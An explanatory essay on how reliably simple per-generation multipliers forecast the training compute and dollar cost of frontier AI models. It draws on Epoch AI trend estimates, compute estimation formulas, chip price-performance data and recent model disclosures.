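# How reliable are simple per-generation multipliers for predicting the cost of training frontier AI models?

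## What a per-generation multiplier is and how it becomes a cost forecast

A per-generation multiplier is a fixed factor by which forecasters assume an AI model's compute, energy or cost grows from one generation to the next. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave the best-known example in *Improving AI* (2023), a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha. He said that the most expensive models cost about $100 million at the time and would cost about $1 billion the following year and perhaps $10 billion in 2025.

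To turn such a ladder into a forecast, the forecaster starts from the cost of a known model and multiplies by ten for each generation separating it from the model in question. But "cost" and "generation" can each mean several things, and a factor of ten that fits one pair of meanings can be badly wrong for another.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Anthropic's models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants in this stage, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*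 (Kaplan, 2026).

The developer then deploys the model by combining it with other software and opening it to users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Every answer a deployed model gives uses more computing, but this inference-time compute does not count towards training.

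Training compute is the total number of operations in both training stages, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, counts that step as two FLOP in its method notes, *Estimation*. It estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵.

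"Frontier model" can mean either one of the models trained with the most compute or one of the most capable models, regardless of compute. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out, while Epoch AI's database now uses the top five. The most capable models only partly overlap with these groups. Based on Anthropic's statements, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) and a comment there note that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than about 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that some of those advanced the frontier of capability. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about five times as much. A forecast of what "the next frontier model" will cost therefore depends a good deal on which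 sense the forecaster uses.

A model generation is a developer's step from one flagship model to its successor. Nobody has standardised how long that step lasts or how much has to change for a model to count as a new generation.

### From operations to dollars

Chip makers publish a peak speed for each chip, in operations per second. Large training runs fall well short of it, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves, counting only operations that contribute to the trained model. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50%.

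Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip to train. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations per second at peak. With 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The same quantities give a price. Suppose, to pick a round number, that renting a V100 costs $2 an hour. Then a dollar buys 1,800 chip-seconds. At 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, those 1,800 seconds contain about 6.75 × 10¹⁶ useful operations, and dividing 8.1 × 10²¹ by that gives $120,000. In general:

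dollar cost = training compute ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × chip-seconds per dollar)

This is an identity, so it holds for any training run if all the terms refer to the same run and the same definition of cost.

The notion of cost enters through the last term, chip-seconds per dollar. For a developer that rents, it is just the inverse of the rental price. A developer that buys its chips pays for the whole cluster up front, and still owns it when the run is over, so charging the full purchase price to one model would make little sense. Amortised cost charges the run with only a share of that price, in proportion to the time it used the hardware. Cottier and colleagues work this out from depreciation. They assume that chips lose value as better ones arrive, at a rate that leaves 72% of the purchase price after a year, and they bill each run for the value lost while it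 was going on:

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly depreciation rate. A chip worth $10,000 at the start of a 90-day run adds about $800 to the cost of the run.

The two ways of counting can give very different figures. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the amortised cost of the final training run, with energy, was $40 million. Using rental prices gives a third figure, on average about twice the amortised one. The choice matters less for forecasting by multiplier, because the three costs have grown at similar rates. Since 2016, amortised cost has grown 2.4 times a year, and rental and hardware purchase costs have each grown 2.5 times a year. A forecaster can use any of the three, but the comparison will be misleading if the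 forecast starts from one kind of cost and is checked against another.

### The identity in growth rates

For a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster knows none of the terms in the identity. Growth rates are easier to come by. Multiplying a chip's peak speed by the chip-seconds a dollar buys gives price-performance, the computing power bought per dollar. If utilisation stays about the same from year to year, it drops out, and what remains is:

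growth in cost = growth in training compute ÷ growth in price-performance

Holding utilisation constant is a fairly safe simplification over long periods because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. A developer that raised it from 30% to 50% would cut its costs by two fifths, but could not keep making gains of that size for long.

The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year, and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Dividing the first by the second implies that training costs grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Epoch's own figure is 3.5.

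That is a good match, though some of it may be luck. The two input rates cover different periods, with the compute trend starting in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023, but this makes little difference. The older depreciation rate in Cottier and colleagues' formula, taken from an earlier study of chip price-performance, corresponds to growth of 1.38 times a year, which gives cost growth of about 3.6 times a year (5 ÷ 1.38). The uncertainty in the inputs matters more. Epoch's 90% intervals are 4 to 6 times a year for compute and 1.36 to 1.66 times for price-performance, and combining the extremes gives cost growth of 2.4 to 4.4 times a year.

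Epoch does not have the developers' invoices, so it estimates training costs from hardware prices and energy use. Agreement among its figures therefore shows that they are consistent with one another, but not that anyone paid those sums. The price-performance figure covers only bare chips at peak speed, whereas the cost of a training run also includes servers, networking and electricity.

### Per generation, per year, per step in capability

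People use the word "multiplier" for growth per generation, growth per year and growth per step in capability, often without saying which.

If generations are T years apart, a multiplier of m per generation equals a yearly multiplier of g = m^(1/T), and a yearly multiplier of g equals m = g^T per generation. The table calculates g for m = 10. Its last row uses the gap between OpenAI's releases of GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 and GPT-4 on 15 March 2023. The right-hand column combines the conversion with the cost identity, for a case where compute, rather than cost, grows tenfold per generation.

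| Years between generations | Yearly growth, if each generation is 10 times the last | Cost growth per generation, if compute grows 10 times and price-performance 1.49 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 2.8 (GPT-3 to GPT-4) | 2.3 | 3.3 |

So "ten times per generation" can mean that costs rise tenfold a year or only a little more than twofold, depending on the time between generations. Amodei's figures step up once a year, so they belong in the top row. Epoch's rate of 3.5 times a year gives a factor of ten per generation only if generations are about 22 months apart. At the rate of 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues found, generations would have to be about 2.6 years apart.

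A different problem, shown in the right-hand column, is that a tenfold increase in compute raises cost by less than tenfold while chips keep getting better value, and by even less the longer the developer waits. A forecaster who hears "ten times per generation" therefore needs to find out whether the speaker meant operations or dollars. Amodei meant dollars, and he expected compute to grow by more than spending because chips were also improving.

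The conversion also fails if the generations are badly chosen. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in November 2022, between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3.5 cost $5 million and GPT-4 cost $40 million, eight times as much. The two came out 107 days apart, so counting that step as a generation gives growth of more than a thousand times a year, which is useless as a forecast. Release dates depend on product decisions as well as on how long it takes to build a larger model, and over short gaps the product decisions dominate.

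A forecast based on a yearly growth rate doesn't require counting generations. Cottier and colleagues start from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and multiply by 2.4 each year. By the start of 2027, 3.8 years later, the cost grows 28-fold to about $1.1 billion, which they round to $1 billion. If GPT-4 had instead cost $100 million, in line with Amodei's figure for the most expensive models of 2023, the same growth rate would reach any given cost about a year sooner.

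Growth per step in capability is the factor by which compute or spending must rise to achieve a fixed improvement, however long that takes. The improvement might be a given fall in pretraining loss or a given number of points on a benchmark. This factor changes whenever developers find better methods, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, shows roughly how much. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that training. If compute grew 5 times a year throughout, a ten-point gain came with about 15 times more compute at the slower pace and only about 3 times more at the faster one. Other things changed as well, so neither number measures the compute needed for ten points. But a forecaster who assumed that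 the next big improvement would take 15 times more compute would have greatly overestimated it, even though compute was growing at the same rate as before.

### Why forecasters use multipliers anyway

Forecasters use multipliers mainly because they have little else. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says labs rarely share even their pretraining loss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that outsiders cannot see inside AI labs, and proposes that developers publish, among other things, how they divide their compute. Of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database, 38% have a figure for training compute, 6% for cost and 2% for utilisation. A forecaster filling in the full identity for each new model would have to guess most of the values.

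Compute estimates are less certain for the models people ask about most. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports of the training time and hardware. Epoch cites it as an example of its least certain class of estimates, whose 90% interval extends a factor of 31 in each direction. When a developer publishes the details of training, little uncertainty remains. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, Epoch gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from chip-hours and utilisation, and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP from the size of the model and its training data.

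A growth rate fitted to many models is less sensitive to bad data than any single estimate. Errors in individual estimates partly average out, and if all the estimates are too low by the same factor, the growth rate is unaffected. But the growth rate will be skewed if the estimates become more biased in one direction over time, for example because developers disclose less and analysts fill the gaps by assuming that the old trend continued.

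Multipliers are also easy to test, because a constant growth rate gives a specific prediction for a specific date. Epoch AI tried this with data up to May 2024. Starting from GPT-3's compute, growth of 4 times a year predicts a largest model of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, and growth of 5 times a year predicts 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 falls between them, at 2 × 10²⁵. However, this test relied on hindsight, because both growth rates came from data that included GPT-4. Epoch also calculated growth rates using only models released before GPT-3, and found 3.2 times a year for notable models in general and 6.9 for frontier models. Over the 2.8 years from GPT-3 to March 2023, those rates predict between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 falls inside that range as well, but the top of the range is more than eight times the bottom.

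## How training compute has grown from one generation to the next

Most people's idea of a model generation comes from OpenAI's GPT series, whose early steps were much bigger than tenfold. According to Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT releases before GPT-5 were roughly a hundred times larger than their predecessors. The table compares each GPT model with the one before it, and the other models with GPT-4.

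| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Step | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | about 10²¹ | | Outside estimate, rounded to a power of ten |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 300× in 1.3 years | Calculation from details OpenAI disclosed |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68× in 2.8 years | Outside estimate from secondhand reports |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | about 2 × 10²⁶ | 10× in 2 years | OpenAI's stated aim, applied to the GPT-4 estimate |
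| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | below 1× in 5 months | Outside estimate, without a total |
| Gemini Ultra | Dec 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.4× GPT-4 after 9 months | Outside estimate |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6× GPT-4 after 1.9 years | Outside estimate from Anthropic's remarks on cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7× GPT-4 after 2.2 years | Outside estimate, speculative |
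| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24× GPT-4 after 2.3 years | Outside estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 5× GPT-4 after 2.8 to 3.7 years | Upper limit disclosed by Anthropic |

The figure for GPT-4.5 is the least certain of the GPT totals. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company had to spread the training run over several clusters while "aiming for another 10x jump" (quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of online notes on the model). If the jump meant compute, the target was about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which OpenAI may or may not have reached.

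Assuming tenfold growth per generation would have underestimated GPT-4's training compute by a factor of about seven. The same assumption would have been about right for GPT-4.5, if OpenAI reached its target, and more than ten times too high for GPT-5. Yearly growth rates are more consistent than per-generation multipliers in the middle of the series, at 4.5 times a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.2 times a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. But the rate from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was far higher, at least 36 times a year using the highest GPT-2 figure that rounding allows.

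### How outsiders estimate compute

If a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data, anyone can count the operations. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So:

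training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, and then by six, gives a training compute of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation counts only those active parameters. Epoch AI uses this method for Doubao-pro, a Chinese model, and rates its estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as high-precision.

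The other standard method starts from the hardware, as in Epoch's ImageGPT example. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. It started from known details of Grok 3's training and assumed how much xAI had scaled up. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* gives xAI's figure for one part of that increase, a tenfold rise in reinforcement learning compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4. An H100 performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, at the precision usual in training. At 30 to 50% utilisation, 246 million hours come to between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a little above that range. Because xAI has published neither the chip-hours nor the total, Epoch's two estimates can easily differ by this much.

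Outsiders know neither the size of many recent models nor the hardware used to train them, so they estimate training compute from costs and from comparisons with other models. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which Epoch AI converts into 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch estimated 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on an older and smaller Claude model and the scale of competitors such as GPT-4.5.

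Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of large models, showed how sensitive such reasoning can be when he replied to backslashN in December 2026. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 series with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter:

6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (120 × 650 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶

After Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶, he lowered the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The same formula then gives 7.3 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of the old figure. These modest changes have a large effect because the number of parameters enters the formula twice, since a larger model also gets more data.

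Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to 机器之心's Chinese account of the disclosure, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Errors in either model's compute estimate affect the estimated growth between them. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that margin means the increase from GPT-3, centrally estimated at 68-fold, could be anywhere from 2-fold to 2,100-fold, or between 1.3-fold and 15-fold a year. A single pair of models is therefore a poor basis for a multiplier, even when the central estimates look reasonable.

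### One database, many growth rates

Fitting a trend to many models avoids this problem, but the forecaster then has to choose which models to include. In 2024 Epoch AI summarised the growth in its data as 4 to 5 times a year, in line with its current rate of 5. The 2024 analysis also includes slower and much faster rates, all from the same database. The last column of the table below shows the total growth each rate implies over 2.8 years, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

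| Sample | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Growth over 2.8 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten largest models, with AlphaGo | from 2018 | 3.3 (2.8–4.1) | 28 |
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) | 52 |
| Ten largest models, without AlphaGo | from 2018 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 56 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) | 91 |
| Ten largest models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) | 107 |
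| Meta's largest models | Jul 2015 to May 2024 | 7 (5–10) | 230 |
| All notable language models | Jun 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 (7.4–12.2) | 550 |

Epoch calls a model "notable" if researchers cite it widely, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, it has historical importance or many people use it. The AlphaGo rows differ because of two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Training them took far more compute than any other model at the time, and most of it went to simulating games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

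The rate of 9.5 for language models has a different cause. Language models were small in 2017 compared with the largest AI systems, so their training compute could grow faster than the frontier until they caught up around 2020. Epoch saw this and recommended the slower rate, but a forecaster could easily have used the faster one, since looking only at language models would seem the obvious choice. Starting from GPT-4, growth of 9.5 times a year predicts 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2025, eight times the estimate for Grok 4. The lowest rate in the table predicts 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about two thirds of the Grok 4 estimate.

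Growth estimates are less certain when they cover short periods. When Epoch fitted only the notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, it estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, a study of AI as a source of national power, needed a growth factor for future frontier models and calculated one from Epoch's notable models. They took the median model of each year. Median compute rose from 6.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023 to 3.0 × 10²⁴ in 2024, a factor of 48, and then to 4.1 × 10²⁴ in 2025, a factor of 1.35. They also list the mean and the maximum for each year, which give quite different factors:

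| Statistic | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median model | 48 | 1.35 | 8.0 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Largest model | 0.76 | 13 | 3.2 |

The median and maximum training compute of notable models grew in different years. In 2024 the median model used much more compute than in 2023, but the largest model with a compute estimate used less than Gemini Ultra had the year before. In 2025 the maximum rose and the median did not.

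Clancy and Naugle attribute the 48-fold jump to the arrival of large language models and use only the factor of 1.35 in their comparison of growth rates. Part of the jump may have another cause, because small models seem to have dropped out of the sample, which raises the median even if nobody trains anything bigger. The number of models with a compute figure fell from 65 to 48 to 37 over the three years, and the smallest compute figure in the sample rose from 5 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP between 2023 and 2024. A median across all notable models is also the wrong statistic for frontier costs. At 1.35 times a year, a tenfold increase would take almost eight years, but the largest run grew 13-fold in the same year that produced this rate.

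### The largest runs and the most capable models

The usual growth rates predicted the compute of the largest training run well until the middle of 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Starting from GPT-4, growth of 5 times a year predicts about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by that date, and growth of 4 times a year predicts 5.2 × 10²⁶. The second prediction is closer than we should expect, given the uncertainty in both models. Unlike the test on GPT-4, this one doesn't rely entirely on hindsight, because Epoch published its range of 4 to 5 times a year in 2024.

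Growth between the two models was less steady. At 5 times a year, the largest training run would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2024, but the first model that Epoch AI places above that level, Grok 3, came out in February 2025. Someone who checked the trend at the end of 2024 would have concluded that it no longer held. Grok 4, released half a year later, would have restored most of their confidence in it.

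In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If training compute had grown 5 times a year since GPT-4, the largest run by then would have used 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twelve times as much as Grok 4. At 4 times a year, it would have used 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either the largest runs have fallen behind these growth rates, or developers have trained larger models without releasing enough information for an estimate. Developers publish so little that the second possibility is hard to rule out, so the lack of a new record is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

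Even before Grok 4, training compute had started to become a weaker guide to which models were best. Transformer estimated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT releases. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI instead used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling post-training. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5 as a disappointment because it thought the model was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's Claude models.

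Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to nearly double, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though the multiplier for the final run shrank.

Epoch also expected the reversal to be temporary and the next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and its successors, which have lower pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports that on OpenAI's own curve, loss fell from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But better methods also lower loss, so the drop doesn't show whether the newer models used more compute.

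In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This is further evidence that models can become more capable without a matching increase in size. If training compute had grown 5 times a year since GPT-4, it would have reached 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, more than eighty times what these models used. Kaplan attributes the difference mainly to better algorithms. The 10²⁶ FLOP level also matters legally because regulators in California and New York use it as a threshold.

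The word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably for Opus 5.5 to do so as well, as Nesov pointed out to backslashN. These are among the company's strongest models. For the sake of argument, he assumes that Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic released it in June 2026, when growth of 5 times a year implied about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the trend would still have been 13 times too high.

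Training compute for the next generation is less clear. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, 机器之心 reports. Nesov guesses that Anthropic will use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in its next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027. His earlier guess was 6 × 10²⁷. Both views could be right, since a company can train a larger model than it needs. But estimates of the next Claude model's training cost will differ by a factor of at least 15, depending on which view a forecaster applies to it.

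### More chips, better chips, longer runs

Training compute grows because developers use more chips, the chips get faster, and the runs last longer. Compute grew about 1,600-fold in the 5.1 years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and this growth can be roughly divided among the three causes. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips, and an H100 is about 8 times as fast at peak. According to Epoch AI, the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, or 5.6 over the 5.1 years. That leaves a factor of about 36 for the number of chips, including any change in utilisation. Per year, faster chips contributed a factor of 1.5, longer runs 1.4 and more chips 2.0.

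Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, although the share is closer to a quarter at the rates above. Longer runs are the part of the growth that can't continue for long.

A training run can be too long, because a developer who starts early has to commit to older chips and methods. Suppose the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of L years gets L years of computing, but its chips and methods are only e^(−gL) times as good as those available at the deadline, where g is their combined rate of improvement. The product L × e^(−gL) is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves 3 times a year and the price-performance of chips 1.35 times, or 4.05 times together. Then g = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

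On its current trend, training time would reach this limit in May 2027, though Epoch's 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. It would reach the limit sooner if methods improved faster. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, the best length for a training run would fall below six months, and some developers' runs might already be too long.

The calculation treats a run as one block with a start and an end, but developers can add new chips during a run. Nesov also suspects, from the loss curves, that OpenAI and Anthropic keep training existing models between releases, which would make it hard to say when a run ends. Still, if training time stops growing and nothing makes up for it, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

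To make up the difference, developers would need even more chips, but growth in the chip supply has slowed. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These figures already include the gains from better chip designs.

For a while, a developer can grow its compute faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing this, and according to Epoch AI the leading labs together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute. But if their compute grew 3.6 times a year while the total grew 2.5 times, their share would double in just under two years, taking them from half of the total to all of it. A single lab could outgrow the supply for longer by taking share from the others or by moving chips from serving customers to training.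 After that, its growth would depend on chip production.

These growth rates can be checked against the capacity of the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Used entirely for one run of 8.6 months at 30 to 50% utilisation, it could deliver between 1.0 and 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If that run began in November 2026, it would end in July 2027, when growth of 4 times a year from GPT-4 implies 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP and growth of 5 times a year implies 2.4 × 10²⁸. A single site could therefore match the slower rate but would fall just short of the faster one. No developer is known to have attempted a run near this size, which suggests that a lack of chips is not what has kept the known record at Grok 4's level.

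Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A full-length training run there could deliver at most about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by September 2028. Growth of 4 times a year would require about that much, and growth of 5 times a year would require 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than three times the site's maximum. Developers could combine several sites, as OpenAI did on a smaller scale for GPT-4.5, but they would have to use most of their largest sites at once.

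Epoch nevertheless wrote in its November 2026 overview that its main trends, including training compute, seem set to continue through 2030. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) write in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that it is unclear whether compute will keep growing at its current rate until then. The supply figures support the more cautious view, unless chip production speeds up again. A tenfold increase in compute takes 17 months at a growth rate of 5 times a year, 22 months if training time is fixed, and two and a half years once developers can grow no faster than the chip supply.

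## What a dollar of computing hardware buys

A cost forecast depends on both training compute and price-performance. Price-performance has improved at a fairly steady rate over long periods, but between one cluster purchase and the next it has sometimes barely changed and sometimes doubled.

### From the price of a chip to the price of an operation

Third-party price guides collected by the software firm IntuitionLabs (2026) list a single H100 at about $25,000 to $31,000 in August 2026, and a server with eight of them at $250,000 to $320,000. The server therefore costs $31,000 to $40,000 per chip, a quarter or a little more above the price of the bare chips. The extra money pays for ordinary processors, memory and the links between the chips, none of which raises the peak speed. Connecting thousands of servers into a training cluster adds the cost of switches and cables.

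The cost per hour then depends on how long the server stays useful. At $35,000 per chip, spreading the price evenly over four years gives $1.00 an hour, and over six years $0.67. With the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, the cost is higher at first, about $1.28 an hour for a new chip. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, financial analysts criticised cloud companies until late 2025 for assuming a six-year life, because the analysts expected older chips to lose value quickly.

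The last step is to divide the hourly cost by the number of useful operations done in an hour. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ of them, so at $1.28 an hour, 10¹⁸ operations cost about 89 cents. They would cost $1.19 at 30% utilisation and 71 cents at 50%.

Memory also affects the price of an operation, because it affects utilisation. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and the guides price it at $30,000 to $55,000. That makes it a bad buy in peak operations per dollar, but its buyers are paying for higher utilisation or for room to run larger models.

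### Number formats

A chip stores each number as a string of binary digits, or bits. A 16-bit format can represent 65,536 different values, an 8-bit format 256, and a 4-bit format 16.

Suppose a developer moves a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on the same H100s. Each number takes half as much space, so the memory can deliver twice as many per second. The arithmetic circuits can also process numbers twice as fast, which raises each chip's peak speed from about 10¹⁵ to about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If utilisation stays the same, the run takes half the chip-hours and costs half as much.

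The run's FLOP count does not change, because it depends only on the numbers of parameters and tokens. But 8-bit operations have larger rounding errors than 16-bit operations, so 10²⁶ 8-bit operations are not the same amount of computing as 10²⁶ 16-bit operations. Developers keep the most sensitive steps in a higher precision, so they save less than half.

An analyst who estimates training compute from chip-hours has to guess the number format. Assuming 16-bit numbers for a run that used 8-bit ones makes the estimate too low by up to half. For Grok 4, the chip-hours gave a range slightly below Epoch AI's total, and training partly in 8-bit numbers would be enough to explain the difference.

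To compare chips with different formats, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each value. By this measure, the H100 performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations a second in either format. The GB300, which Nvidia began selling in volume in 2025, performs roughly 200 times as many as the P100 from 2016. A plain count of operations would make the ratio about 800, because the P100's fastest format has 16 bits and the GB300's has 4.

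Counting bits only partly solves the problem. The GB300 can do about 1.5 times as many 4-bit operations a second as the older GB200, but no more 16-bit operations. By Epoch's figures, it delivers 32% more performance per dollar. If that figure is based on 4-bit speed, the GB300 costs about 13% more than the GB200, so a developer training in 16-bit would pay about 13% more per operation on it.

Number formats make costs harder to forecast because their gains come all at once and soon run out. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 doubles nominal speed twice and leaves few bits to remove. In a year when a developer makes one of these moves and chips also improve by their usual factor of 1.49, a dollar buys up to three times as many operations. With that full gain, a fivefold increase in compute would multiply the cost by 1.7 instead of the usual 3.4, and the factor would return to 3.4 the next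 year.

### How fast price-performance has improved

In older work, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every two to two and a half years, or grew 32 to 41% a year. Its hardware study sampled 47 machine-learning accelerators from 2010 to 2023 and 1,948 graphics chips (GPUs, the type Nvidia sells for AI) from 2006 to 2021, according to an account republished by ALLPCB, an electronics site.

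The current estimate of 49% a year uses quarterly data on 24 chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of all the chips sold by the total spent on them, so each chip counts in proportion to what buyers spent on it. The estimate's 90% interval includes the upper part of the older range, so it's not clear that progress has sped up. The rate is similar over a longer period. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after inflation, and offers about 37 times the performance per dollar, which is a gain of 49% a year over the nine years between them.

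These rates are in constant dollars. In ordinary dollars, which is what most cost forecasts are about, the current estimate is 45%.

Growth has been very uneven. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money went on H100s, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, GB200 and GB300. The table shows how accurate a forecast would have been if it had taken one quarter's average price-performance and assumed 49% growth over the following year. The averages are calculated from Epoch's quarterly figures for sales and prices.

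| Chips bought in | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Predicted a year earlier | Error in the predicted cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2023 | 0.87 | | |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 1.29 | 24% too low |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 1.45 | 35% too high |

The errors nearly cancel over the full two years. Growth of 49% a year from the second quarter of 2023 predicts 1.92 for the second quarter of 2025, within about 2% of the actual figure. Epoch fitted the rate to the same data, so this isn't a real test, but it shows that a rate can be right over two years and still give a badly wrong price for a cluster bought halfway through. The spurt may have ended, since price-performance rose by less than 3% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

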